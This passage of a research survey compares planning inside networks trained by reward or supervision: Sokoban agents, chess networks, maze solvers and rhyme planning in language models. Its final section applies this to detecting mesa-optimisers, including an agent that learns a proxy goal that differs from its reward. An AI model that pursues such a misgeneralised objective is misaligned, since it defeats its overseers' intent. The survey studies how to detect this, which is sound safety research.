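With six layers, the network can climb only five edges. For longer paths, it also climbs from other nodes at the same time and stores the results at positions with no other remaining use, such as commas. The last layers then join overlapping paths. For example, if the final position holds the chain from B through C to the goal, and another position holds the chain from A through E to B, the network can combine them into one path from A to the goal.

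When this isn't enough, the network favours children of the current node that have children of their own. Brinkmann and colleagues call this one-step look-ahead, but it is closer to a heuristic, because it only checks whether a child is an immediate dead end. It works fairly well on long paths, where these trees tend to have fewer branches.

The researchers tested the backward chaining explanation with causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of activation patching. If the explanation is right, the head in layer 3 should carry only the identity of the node two edges above the goal. They therefore replaced its output with the output from a different tree that had the same node in that place, and did the equivalent for the other layers. They measured how much of the network's performance survived:

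(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

Here L_model is the network's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacement, and L_random is the loss from guessing. The result was close to 100% for paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the explanation still fitted the first four layers but not the last two.

Brinkmann and colleagues also patched the positions that hold the extra paths. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that, which is where the network should start to need them. The network didn't depend on these paths alone, partly because of the fallback rule. They trained the network on edges in random order but analysed only inputs that listed the edges from the bottom of the tree upwards. Their preliminary checks suggest that the network works in much the same way with other orders.

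This is some of the best evidence that a network can learn a multi-step internal procedure from answers alone. It is weaker evidence of internal search. The network finds a route before taking the first step, but climbing from child to parent involves no choices, so it never has to compare routes.

### Mazes, chess puzzles and extra iterations

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks on mazes and chess puzzles as well as prefix sums. The maze networks learned from 50,000 mazes on a 9×9 grid, with labels that marked the squares on the shortest path. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of a set of 13×13 mazes, and over 70% when run for five more. The chess networks learned the best moves in 600,000 easy Lichess puzzles, and extra iterations modestly improved their results on harder puzzles.

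In one maze, the network's output showed two routes from the start after four iterations and only the correct route after seven, but by the ninth a few squares were wrong again. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call such deterioration "overthinking" and make two changes to prevent it.

The first change, recall, feeds the original puzzle back into the network at every iteration. If φ is the network's current set of activations and x is the puzzle, each iteration computes

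φ_new = r(φ, x)

where r is the same block of layers every time. The second change, progressive training, runs the network for a random number of iterations and then trains it only on what it does in the next few. The network can't rely on knowing how many iterations have passed, so it has to learn a step that improves the answer from any starting point.

The table shows each design's best average accuracy. The researchers trained the maze networks on 9×9 mazes and tested the chess networks on the 100,000 puzzles just above the training set in difficulty.

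| Network | 59×59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Not recurrent | 0% | 61.2% |
| Recurrent | 0% | 78.8% |
| Recurrent, progressive training | 0% | 82.3% |
| Recurrent, recall | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Recurrent, both | 97.3% | 82.7% |

With both changes, a network also solved 74% of 201×201 mazes. It needed about 2,000 iterations, though it had trained with at most 30. When the researchers replaced its activations partway through with those from a different maze, it recovered and solved the maze it was being shown.

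The chess results are less impressive. The non-recurrent network was about 11 percentage points worse even on new puzzles as hard as those in training, so only part of its deficit on harder puzzles comes from a failure to extrapolate. Bansal and colleagues found that even their best networks seemed to reach a ceiling on much harder puzzles. They did not check whether the chess networks represented later moves internally.

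*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) found that the maze network's method is narrower than it seems. The training mazes had no loops, and the start was always at a dead end. When the researchers added loops, accuracy fell quickly, and running more than 30 iterations made no difference. On 143,000 mazes, with and without loops, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including on mazes where dead-end filling gives the wrong answer. FAR AI's 2023 project had found the same method inside a maze network.

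The network's behaviour doesn't match dead-end filling perfectly. When the start had more than one open neighbour, its accuracy on 9×9 mazes dropped from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would still have worked. Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on some mazes with loops. These networks did much better on mazes with loops but worse on larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match their behaviour to a known algorithm.

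Dead-end filling removes squares until only the path is left, without evaluating where any particular route would lead. Larger mazes need more rounds of filling, so this method explains the benefit of extra iterations without any planning. It is enough to reproduce every label in mazes without loops, so training did not require the network to learn anything more general.

Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) note in *DART* that overthinking can persist in small networks despite progressive training. They train a second network to distinguish the solver's answers from slightly blurred versions of the correct ones, and train the solver to make the two harder to tell apart. They report better and steadier accuracy on mazes, chess and Sudoku.

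The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a newer design, updates two sets of activations at different rates and learns from completed Sudoku grids and maze paths. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that its Sudoku answers improved over 16 rounds, while its answers to 30×30 mazes mostly settled after the first update. By the end, probes could read facts such as rule violations and whether a path connected the start to the goal with about 90% accuracy. But removing the probes' directions from the activations had about the same effect as removing random ones, so the probes don't show how the network reaches its answer.

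*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) argues that HRM in effect guesses. As the network repeats its computation, its activations can settle into any of several stable states. Some of these states correspond to wrong solutions, and the network usually stays in the first stable state it reaches. A planner that evaluated its candidate solutions should be able to abandon a wrong one.

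### Comparison with the Sokoban agent

Like the Sokoban agent, Bansal and colleagues' maze solver is a recurrent convolutional network that does better with extra time to compute and can handle larger puzzles than those it was trained on.

The maze-solving network and the Sokoban agent differ mainly in how much their training specifies. A maze label marks every square on the route, and the network outputs a map of the same kind, so one would expect to find a route in its activations. The Sokoban agent outputs a single move at a time, and its rewards don't specify a route, so the routes that Bush and colleagues decoded from its memory are more informative about what the agent learned to do by itself.

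Progressive training directly encourages the maze network to keep improving its answer, and a poor early answer does no harm if a later iteration corrects it. By contrast, the Sokoban agent can't take back a bad push, so its training encouraged working out consequences before acting, but the penalty for each step also discouraged delay.

### When the labels contain the search

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied transformers that write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it runs out of new nodes, then goes back and tries another. The graphs are directed, meaning their connections run one way, and can contain loops and dead ends. The label 1, 2, 1, 3, for example, means that the search went from node 1 to node 2, returned to node 1, and then tried node 3.

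A two-layer transformer can provably search a tree efficiently by writing out each step as text. The first layer links each node in the text to the one before it. In the second layer, one attention head gives a high score to every unvisited child of the current node, and another gives a lower score to the node the search came from. The network therefore moves to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise goes back. This is a real search, but most of it takes place in the text. Because the text records where the search has been, the network can write the next step without looking ahead.

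Additional layers can add internal look-ahead. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can check whether a move leads to the target within

L = 1 + 2^(k − 3)

steps. The network stores, for each edge, which nodes the search could reach from it within a certain distance. An extra layer combines these sets and doubles the distance, much as two people who each know the area within a mile of their homes can pool what they know. Three layers give a horizon of 2 steps, six layers give 9 and ten layers give 129. Brinkmann and colleagues' network gained only one edge per layer, apart from the paths it merged.

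The check returns only yes or no, so the network may still take a longer route than necessary. More importantly, Ma and Sojoudi constructed the weights for these deeper networks by hand. Their proof shows that such a network exists, but training may not find it. By the same formula, T82's 15 layers would allow a horizon of 4,097 steps, yet its look-ahead is barely detectable at the seventh move. Chess is also a harder case, because the construction requires an input that lists every edge of the graph, and no chess network receives a list of all the positions it could reach.

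Ma and Sojoudi's proof about learning covers only the two-layer network, under quite restrictive assumptions:

- The first layer is already in place, and training changes only the weights that control attention in the second.
- Those weights start from specially chosen small values.
- All the training examples use the same graph and the same search through it, with the names of the nodes shuffled.

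Under these conditions, training produces a rule that works on every graph with the same number of nodes. This is strong generalisation from very narrow data, but the data contain each move of the search, including when to turn back, so the result doesn't show that a network would learn to search from answers alone.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) studies a transformer trained on the written steps of a Sudoku-solving program's search, with markers for where the program started a guess and where it gave up on one. The transformer correctly completed 97.5% of new grids. Its middle layers represent which digits already appear in each row, column and 3×3 box, and probes could read this information perfectly. Changing the activations as if a digit were already present in the relevant row, column and box changed the network's preferred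 move in 99% of cases.

Kniazev and Fijalkow found neurons in the last layer that each detect when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. These mechanisms apply the rules to the current grid, while the guessing and backtracking appear in the written steps. They didn't test whether the network also works through a guess internally before writing it.

### Planning a rhyme

Language models learn mostly from finished text, which contains no search steps. A writer may have chosen the end of a line before its beginning, and a model might learn to do the same because that helps predict the words in between. In an experiment with rhyming couplets, Ma and Rui compared two places where 14 language models might keep the information that determines the rhyme, the line break and the last word of the first line.

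The experiment used five pairs of prompts, such as a first line ending in either "fright" or "fear", with 20 completions for each pair. The table shows how often the second line switched to the new rhyme when all layers were patched at once.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
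| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten smaller models outside the table, patching the line break switched the rhyme in at most 7% of completions, so Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models in which this patch had a clear effect. Model size alone can't explain the difference, since the largest Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui don't know which feature of Gemma-3-27B's design or training is responsible.

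In Gemma-3-27B, the information that matters for the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30, as shown by replacing activations one layer at a time. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of it. Transferring only the information that these heads bring from the last word switched the rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with 63% for replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but they are far above the other models' results.

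The experiment shows that Gemma-3-27B prepares for the rhyme before it starts the second line, but not that it has chosen a word by then. Three of the five heads attend almost entirely to the last word of the first line, so they may just copy its sound to the line break for later use. Ma and Rui counted any word that rhymed, so the switch to a new rhyme would look the same whether the model had chosen a word or only copied a sound. Hanna and Ameisen's "accountant" example comes closer to a plan, because it involves a particular later word.

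## Does planning depend on the training signal?

The evidence of internal planning is stronger for the Sokoban agent, which learned from reward, than for any of the supervised networks. The table compares the agent with the main supervised cases.

| Network | Task | Architecture | Training signal | Internal evidence | Strongest justified claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3), studied by Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues | Sokoban | Recurrent, convolutional | Reward for its own moves | Probes read routes, edits to the routes change behaviour, and the weights partly explain how routes form | Forms plans, drops blocked routes and acts on the result |
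| T82, studied by Jenner and colleagues | Chess | Transformer, 15 layers | Results of another network's search | Patching and ablation show that the third move's square affects the first move | Looks ahead in some tactical positions |
| Stockfish-trained transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | Chess | Transformer, 16 layers | Stockfish's evaluation of each move | None that tests look-ahead | Approximates the results of a search in new positions |
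| Tree transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues | Path through a small tree | Transformer, 6 layers | The correct path | Causal tests support backward chaining | Works out short routes before the first step |
| Maze network of Bansal and colleagues | Mazes | Recurrent, convolutional | The squares on the correct path | Limited; its outputs mostly match dead-end filling | Learned a repeated procedure that needs no planning |

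Look-ahead doesn't require reward training. T82 learned only from labels, although reward helped train the network that produced them. The tree transformer also computes its route in advance, and reward played no part in producing its labels.

These cases can't show whether reward makes planning more likely, because they differ in nearly every column. The Sokoban agent is also far smaller than T82, and only T82 has to allow for an opponent's replies. The evidence isn't directly comparable, because researchers have changed the Sokoban agent's routes by editing its activations, but nobody has made T82 follow a different line of play this way. This gap could reflect a real difference between the networks or only the methods researchers have tried on each.

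### Reasons to expect reward to matter

A reward-trained agent learns from the results of its own moves, including its mistakes. A Sokoban solver never pushes a box into a corner with no target, so a network that copies the solver is never trained on what happens next. Early in training, a reward-trained agent makes such pushes constantly and fails the level each time, which could teach it to work out where a push leads before making it.

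A robot trained to copy an expert can fail even with unlimited data. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained simulated robot arms on scripted demonstrations, generating new ones throughout training. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once did far better. One possible reason is that small errors add up and take the robot into situations the demonstrations don't cover, though Park and Levine cite evidence that this can't be the whole explanation.

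This argument concerns which situations the training data cover rather than the training signal, because supervised training can also use situations the learner itself produces. AlphaZero's network learns from positions in its own games, and a search supplies the labels for its move probabilities. T82 learned to look ahead even though its training positions came from an earlier model.

A second argument is that a reward-trained agent must discover long solutions without being shown any. Bush and colleagues discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, so a reward 30 steps away kept about 40% of its value. With the usual Sokoban rewards, the 10 points for finishing a level in 30 steps are therefore worth about 4 points now, compared with 1 point for pushing a box onto a target immediately. This gives the agent a reason to pass up an easy push if it would make the level unsolvable.

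But an agent can discover solutions during training without planning when it acts. Trial and error over millions of levels is a kind of search, and the network might keep only the results, as heuristics that usually work. Having to discover solutions therefore explains planning only if heuristics aren't enough. They may fall short in Sokoban because levels vary a lot and a single push can make a level unsolvable, but that would apply equally to a network trained to copy a solver.

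Reward can also encourage useful delay, such as the pacing of FAR AI's agent. Training on the moves of a solver that finds the shortest solution would discourage this habit, because those moves include no extra steps. Here the training signal probably does affect how the agent gets time to compute. But delaying is worthwhile only if the network already has a computation that benefits from the extra time. The maze networks also learned to use extra rounds of computation, without any reward.

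### Reasons to expect it not to

Reward training and supervised training both adjust a network according to its outputs. If a planner and a large set of heuristics give the same probabilities in every training situation, neither kind of training directly favours one over the other. The signal could still matter, because two signals can change the parameters in a different order, and training may settle on different internal methods that produce equally good outputs.

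Predicting labels produced by a search can also require look-ahead. In Jenner and colleagues' main example, the knight sacrifice is correct only because of a rook move two moves later, so a network that considers the rook move can predict the label better. T82 fits this argument well because every move in a Sokoban solver's solution depends on the moves that follow.

Solver labels can be arbitrary, however, because a Sokoban level often has several equally short solutions that deal with the boxes in a different order, and the solver returns only one. Even a network that plans well can't predict which one, and cloning penalises it for choosing another. In reward training, all of these solutions earn the same reward. Search distillation partly avoids the problem, because visit counts can show that two moves are about equally good.

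A third argument is that limited capacity favours a general procedure under either signal. A network can't store the solution to every possible level or position, and a procedure that works on all of them takes fewer parameters. This argument is plausible, but the procedure doesn't have to be planning. For example, the maze network's dead-end filling is compact and also works on much larger mazes. Limited capacity might also favour planning more strongly in the small Sokoban agent than in T82, which has about 84 times as many parameters and can store many more patterns.

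### Other possible causes

In two of the earlier studies, researchers kept the kind of training signal the same and changed something else, and the network's behaviour or internal representations changed considerably.

Bush and colleagues' reward-trained agents represent their future moves differently in Mini PacMan than in Sokoban. The Sokoban agent seems to plan to the end of the level, while the Mini PacMan agent often seems to plan only as far as a target such as a power pill. So the task affects what kind of plan a reward-trained network forms, or at least how easily researchers can find it.

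The range of mazes in the training data affected what the maze networks learned. When Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on data that included mazes with loops, those networks did not behave like the dead-end filling algorithm. The Sokoban agent trained on 900,000 varied levels, and that variety may have done as much as the reward to rule out simpler methods.

Recurrence isn't necessary for look-ahead, since T82 and the tree transformer look ahead without it. It may help a network plan further ahead by letting it repeat the same step. The Sokoban agent's plans reach much further than T82's, but an opponent's choices make a chess line much harder to extend than a box's route, so recurrence may not be the main reason for the difference.

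A memory or set of tokens laid out like the board probably helps a network store future moves. The Sokoban agent and T82 both have one, although they were trained differently.

Differences in label quality can also look like effects of the training signal. Ruoss and colleagues' supervised networks played much weaker chess when they learned only Stockfish's best move than when they learned its evaluations. Comparing only the weaker networks with a reward-trained network could make reward look better because the best-move labels contained little information.

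### One small network trained both ways

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to training the same network on a planning task, once with supervised learning and once with reward, and comparing the internals of the two results. A transformer with one layer and one attention head received a start and a target in a graph of 100 nodes connected by one-way links, and had to write out a path from one to the other, node by node.

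The transformer first learned from randomly generated paths between about 20% of the connected pairs. Wang and colleagues then continued training from this starting point in different ways. More supervised training on the same paths made the transformer worse at pairs it had never seen, while policy-gradient training, which rewarded valid paths, made it better at them.

They explain the difference mathematically, assuming that the transformer chooses the next node from the target t and the current node u alone. The supervised loss is then lowest when the probability of moving to node k is

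p(k | t, u) = N(t, u, k) / Σ N(t, u, j)

where N(t, u, k) is the number of times the training paths heading for t go from u to k, and the sum runs over every possible next node j. If 24 of 30 such paths go from u to A and the other 6 go to B, the transformer learns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, even if both choices are equally good. If no training path to t passes through u, the loss doesn't constrain the transformer's choice there at all.

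In policy-gradient training with a reward R of 1 for a valid path and 0 for an invalid one, the loss for a path is

L = −R · Σ log p(next node)

summed over the steps of the path. For a valid path, this is the supervised loss, and for an invalid path it is zero. The policy gradient therefore amounts to supervised training on the transformer's own successes. It does better because the transformer keeps finding valid paths that weren't in the original data.

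This suggests that the advantage comes from the new data. A supervised network that received the same successful paths, in the same order, would learn the same thing. The result doesn't apply exactly to the Sokoban agent, whose training subtracts an estimate of future reward and so also makes actions less likely when the outcome is worse than estimated.

Wang and colleagues also compared the learned weights on Blocksworld, a task about rearranging stacks of blocks. Supervised training had given low weights to some valid moves that were rare in the data, and the reward-trained versions represented the valid moves more completely. The transformer stores which nodes are linked and which can reach the target, then picks a next node that satisfies both conditions. Reward training improved this stored information, but the experiment doesn't show that the transformer works through a sequence of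 future nodes, so it isn't evidence that reward produced internal planning.

Reward design also made a large difference when Wang and colleagues tried Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the total future reward of each choice. When they rewarded only complete valid paths, accuracy fell to almost zero. When they rewarded reaching the target and penalised each invalid step, Q-learning did clearly better than the policy gradient on unseen pairs. Reward-based training methods can therefore produce very different results, and a comparison that uses only one of them can't be generalised to all of them.

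### Language models that play Sokoban

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Sokoban with a single box on a 6×6 board, using either 3,981 moves made by a solver or written reasoning that led to correct answers. The models trained only on moves did much worse on larger boards and with two boxes, but training on written reasoning improved results considerably. When Lin and colleagues also varied the names of the moves in the instructions, the supervised models matched or beat their reward-trained models.

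The written reasoning came from a model that had learned Sokoban through reward training. The experiment therefore shows that supervised training can pass on much of what reward training produced, but not that supervised training would have produced it independently. Lin and colleagues measured only behaviour, so the models might also have copied the results of the reasoning without learning to plan internally.

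*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) reverses the comparison by giving the same reward training to models first trained on different labels. The researchers started with a model that can write text and generate pictures. One version learned to output only moves. Three others learned to generate a picture of the board after each proposed move, and two of these also learned to consider alternatives. After supervised training on two-box puzzles, the basic picture-generating version solved 40% of four-box puzzles when it saw the real board every five moves, while the moves-only version solved 2%.

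All four versions then practised on three-box puzzles, with a reward only for solving them. The version that output only moves went from solving almost none of its training puzzles to solving about 15%, but it still solved almost none of a separate set designed to punish careless moves. The other three improved substantially on both sets. The same reward thus had very different effects depending on what each version had learned from its earlier labels.

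The planning here happens mostly in the generated pictures and text, where anyone can inspect it. When the researchers replaced the pictures with blank ones, success on four-box puzzles fell from 40% to 1%. The reward training lasted only 200 updates, whereas Bush and colleagues' agent trained for 250 million steps. The version that output only moves failed, but that doesn't rule out reward eventually producing planning without help from labels.

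### New mechanisms or better use of old ones

A related question is whether reward training creates new ways of reasoning in a language model or teaches it to use existing ones more often. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) compares nine reasoning models with the base models they were made from, which had learned to predict text but had no special training in reasoning.

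1. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result, using the model's activations.
2. For each category, they trained a steering vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning.
3. They let the base model solve maths problems. Where its next word differed from the reasoning model's, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

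They then measured how much of the difference in accuracy this combination, the hybrid, recovered:

(hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The average share recovered was about 76% for four models trained by reward and 11% for four trained on another model's written reasoning. Of the nine reasoning models, the three that started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, give the fairest comparison. The table shows the share recovered on three sets of maths problems.

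| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reward | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Written reasoning | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Written reasoning, then reward | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that training with reward mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while training on written reasoning can add new ones. If so, supervised training might be the more likely source of a new planning mechanism in a language model.

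A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that a reward-trained model trains on its own outputs, so it may stay closer to its base model, and a small change is easier to reproduce with a few vectors. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors might be bad at capturing what supervised training changes. The three models also learned from different data.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, controlled the data better by training the same small maths model on the same problems, once with written solutions and once with reward. Every 100 updates, they identified the attention heads that seemed to matter for competition problems but hadn't mattered in the original model. Supervised training added many such heads, and most remained until the end. Reward training added only a few at a time, and their number rose and fell with the reward. The two final sets of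 heads overlapped very little.

This is good evidence that the training signal can change what happens inside a network even when the architecture and problems are the same. The role of the heads is less certain. In a different model with 7 billion parameters, turning off the supposed reasoning heads raised accuracy on one competition from 40% to 53.3%. Park and colleagues didn't match the supervised and reward-trained models for accuracy, so some of the internal differences may reflect how well each model had learned the task.

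Neither study tested for look-ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) did, but it compared a base model with an instruction-tuned one. The researchers counted a feature as planning if it represented a later word and if suppressing it removed that word and changed the text leading up to it. The base version of Gemma-2-2B already planned in this sense on some programming tasks, and the tuned version did so more successfully. The researchers chose tasks that the tuned version could solve, which gave it an advantage. Still, the base model's planning is further evidence that training a model to predict text can be enough to produce planning.

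These results may not apply to the Sokoban agent. A language model starts reward training with what it learned from text. The Sokoban agent started with random parameters, so it had no planning mechanism to reuse and must have learned one during reward training.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained one architecture by reward and by supervision on the same planning task, then used the same methods to look for internal plans in both. Bush and colleagues varied the architecture and the game but trained every agent by reward. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained DRC networks to imitate an expert, but they only measured how well the networks played.

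A direct test would train three identical DRC(3,3) networks on the same Sokoban levels. The first would learn from reward, the second from a solver's moves, and the third from the moves of the reward-trained agent. Researchers would repeat each kind of training several times from different random initial parameters, because a single network might be unusual.

Researchers would have to compare networks that solve about the same share of levels, because a weak player's erratic moves are harder for a probe to predict. They could save copies of each network throughout training and compare those with similar success rates. They would train new probes for each network to predict its later moves, then repeat the shortcut and corridor interventions and the tests with waiting steps.

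The reward-trained network would presumably plan, as earlier reward-trained networks did. Here, a network counts as planning only if researchers can read its routes and redirect it by changing them. The table shows what researchers could learn from the other two networks under this definition.

| Trained on solver's moves | Trained on agent's moves | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Plans | The task and architecture are enough, and reward isn't needed |
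| Doesn't plan | Plans | The agent's moves, or the situations they lead to, favour planning even without reward |
| Plans | Doesn't plan | The solver's labels require planning more than the agent's do |
| Doesn't plan | Doesn't plan | Something about learning from reward favours planning, beyond the moves it produces |

The first outcome seems most likely, since supervised networks have learned look-ahead in less suitable architectures. But the difference could also be one of degree. A network trained on solver moves might plan shorter routes, or gain less from waiting because it never learned to delay. Researchers might also be able to read its routes but find that changing them has no effect, which would mean the network represents its future moves without using them to choose the next one.

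Two additional networks would make the other outcomes easier to interpret. The first would learn the solver's moves in situations that the reward-trained agent had reached, including after its mistakes. If this network planned and the ordinary solver-trained one didn't, the difference in situations would be the likely reason. The second would copy the agent's moves and also learn to predict the agent's future reward. The reward-trained agent also learns to make this prediction, which might encourage planning even if the reward's effect on its moves does not.

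The DRC may suit Sokoban so well that it learns to plan under almost any training signal, which would hide a real difference between signals. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with a ResNet, which is not recurrent and for which the evidence of planning is only preliminary.

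## What the cases imply for detecting goal-directed optimisation

Researchers can draw some lessons about detecting mesa-optimisers without waiting for that experiment. The term comes from the AI safety paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser because it searches for good parameters. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that is also an optimiser ("mesa" is Greek for "below").

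The definition is about how a system works, so good results alone don't satisfy it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did the optimising. A chess network could likewise play well without searching if all the optimising happened during training and left only good heuristics.

### Applying the definition

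Hubinger and colleagues admit that there is no general and precise definition of an optimiser, which makes it hard to judge whether a particular network is one. Splitting their definition into four conditions helps.

| Condition | Sokoban agent | Leela's T82 | Stockfish-trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents several options | Yes, alternative routes for a box | Yes, two continuations in some puzzles | Untested |
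| Searches among them | Partly: extends routes, drops blocked ones and keeps one | Not shown | Untested inside the network |
| Explicitly represents an objective | Disputed | Not shown for its choice of move | Outputs a chance of winning |
| Selects options by that objective | Partly | Not shown | Ordinary code does this |

The Sokoban agent comes closest to goal-directed optimisation. The 2025 account of its mechanism covered a single network. In the version of the path-channel paper published at ICLR, Taufeeque and colleagues also report extension kernels and winner-takes-all competition in four other networks trained from different random starts, so the search-like part of the mechanism is not peculiar to one network.

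The evidence for goal-directed optimisation is weakest on whether the agent represents an objective. Targets start routes and obstacles cancel them, so the path channels carry some information about what the agent should achieve. But their activations do not reflect the penalty for each step, and the competition between routes favours down over right even when both are equally good.

In their ICLR 2026 talk, Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless called the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". Their slides define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some evaluation criterion. This is the part of the mechanism they describe most cautiously. In the paper, they go further and answer yes to the question of whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. FAR AI had used the label before anyone had traced the mechanism. In their 2024 summary, Taufeeque and colleagues called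 the network a mesa-optimiser but added that it might not behave as a utility maximiser, a system that consistently picks whatever scores highest on some fixed measure.

The label fits the Sokoban agent if any internal quantity used to choose between plans counts as an objective, but it is too strong if the network must represent its goal separately from its procedure for reaching it. Hubinger and colleagues' phrase "explicitly represented" suggests the stricter reading, so the agent is probably best described as a partial example.

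T82 falls short at an earlier step, because nobody has shown that it compares lines of play. Its policy output also might not use the value output's estimate to choose a move.

The player that Ruoss and colleagues built around their Stockfish-trained transformer satisfies a simple version of all four conditions when it picks the highest-rated legal move. But programmers wrote the code that compares the moves, and the network only supplies the scores. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this arrangement as a possible way to discourage mesa-optimisation, since the more searching the hand-written code does, the less the network has to do.

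Comparing single moves still leaves the network with a lot to work out. Hubinger and colleagues thought that an ordinary reward-trained network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. The Stockfish-trained transformer learned from labels rather than reward, but it is a good test of the idea because it plays very well without an outside program searching further ahead.

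### Planning a route and having a goal

Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about what a mesa-optimiser would optimise for. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. It might learn to head for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which from its behaviour in training. In a building with blue doors and other red objects, it might skilfully find its way to a red object instead of a door.

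They therefore distinguish the mesa-objective, which the network uses in its search, from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from its actions. The Sokoban agent shows how the two can differ. It keeps whichever of two routes connects first, which is usually the shorter one. An observer would therefore conclude that it tries to save steps, as its reward encourages, and would predict the wrong route in the level where the longer one had a head start. Taufeeque and colleagues call this mismatch with the reward benign, which is true in Sokoban.

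It is also unclear how much of a goal the agent has. It can plan routes to targets anywhere on the board, including extra targets that were not present in training. But the targets are part of the picture it receives, and it always treats them the same way. There is no evidence that the same mechanism could plan to put boxes in corners or keep them away from targets.

The experiments that redirected the agent edited its routes, so they tested whether it follows a plan. To test for a goal, researchers could edit the channels that mark targets so that the network represents a target on an empty square, then see whether it forms a route there. They would have to repeat the edit at every tick because the network keeps receiving the real board as input. If this worked, the agent would have a goal that researchers could change, but only by moving it from one square to another.

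FAR AI's 2023 maze project shows why this kind of flexibility should be interpreted cautiously. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls its network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a loop-free maze, but concludes that this narrow range of goals makes the network of little use for studying more capable mesa-optimisers.

The more worrying possibility is a general search procedure with what some researchers call a goal slot, a place in the network that holds the objective and could hold a different one instead. In the online post about the chess work by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner thought it quite unlikely that Leela has one, though the project didn't look for it. Jenner expects any search in Leela to be specific to chess and full of heuristics, and points out that it could work without representing the aim of winning anywhere.

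This is one reason Jenner rated the results as "only mildly useful for AI safety", though scientifically interesting. Another is that Jenner knew of no compelling safety use for a vague understanding of a network's overall algorithm. A probe may find a particular dangerous component without that understanding. Jenner's co-authors may not share these views.

The estimate seems about right for the specific mechanisms, such as an attention head that links two squares. The finding that a network trained only on labels can look ahead may be more useful, because it affects which networks researchers should check.

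### Training history as a screen

Someone without time to inspect every network has good reasons to start with the reward-trained ones. The clearest known case of internal planning is in a reward-trained network. Training on reward also doesn't specify a method, so a network can find a strategy that experts never demonstrated and its designers didn't expect. And reward-trained agents usually act over many steps, which makes planning more useful.

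Goal-directed optimisation can't be ruled out in a network just because its training was supervised, as T82 and the tree transformer show. Supervised labels can also come from a search program or a reward-trained model, in which case the network learns from the results of that system's optimisation.

Even a network's training history can be hard to establish, as the conflicting descriptions of Leela's networks show. A language model may learn first from ordinary text, then from reasoning written by a reward-trained model, and then from its own rewards. An inspector who knew only about the last stage would know little about where the model's abilities came from.

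Hubinger and colleagues mostly discuss reinforcement learning but say that mesa-optimisers could arise elsewhere. Their main argument about when to expect them doesn't depend on the training signal at all. They imagine that training has a fixed amount of optimisation to spend, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. It can spend this on tuning the network's behaviour for particular situations or on building a network that does some optimising itself. Each situation then receives

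(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. P is the total available to training, N is the number of different situations, x is how much optimisation the network does whenever it acts, and f(x) is what it costs training to build a network that can do this.

More variety in the situations a network faces favours mesa-optimisers. Suppose adding one bit of internal optimisation in every situation takes 20 bits of optimisation from training. If there were only five situations, training could use those 20 bits on heuristics instead and give each situation 4 bits, which is better than 1. With 1,000 situations, heuristics would give each one only 0.02 bits, so internal optimisation would be far better.

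Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that every situation needs completely different behaviour, but chess positions have a lot in common, which may be why heuristics work so well there. The model still suggests that an inspector should ask how varied the training was before asking whether it used reward.

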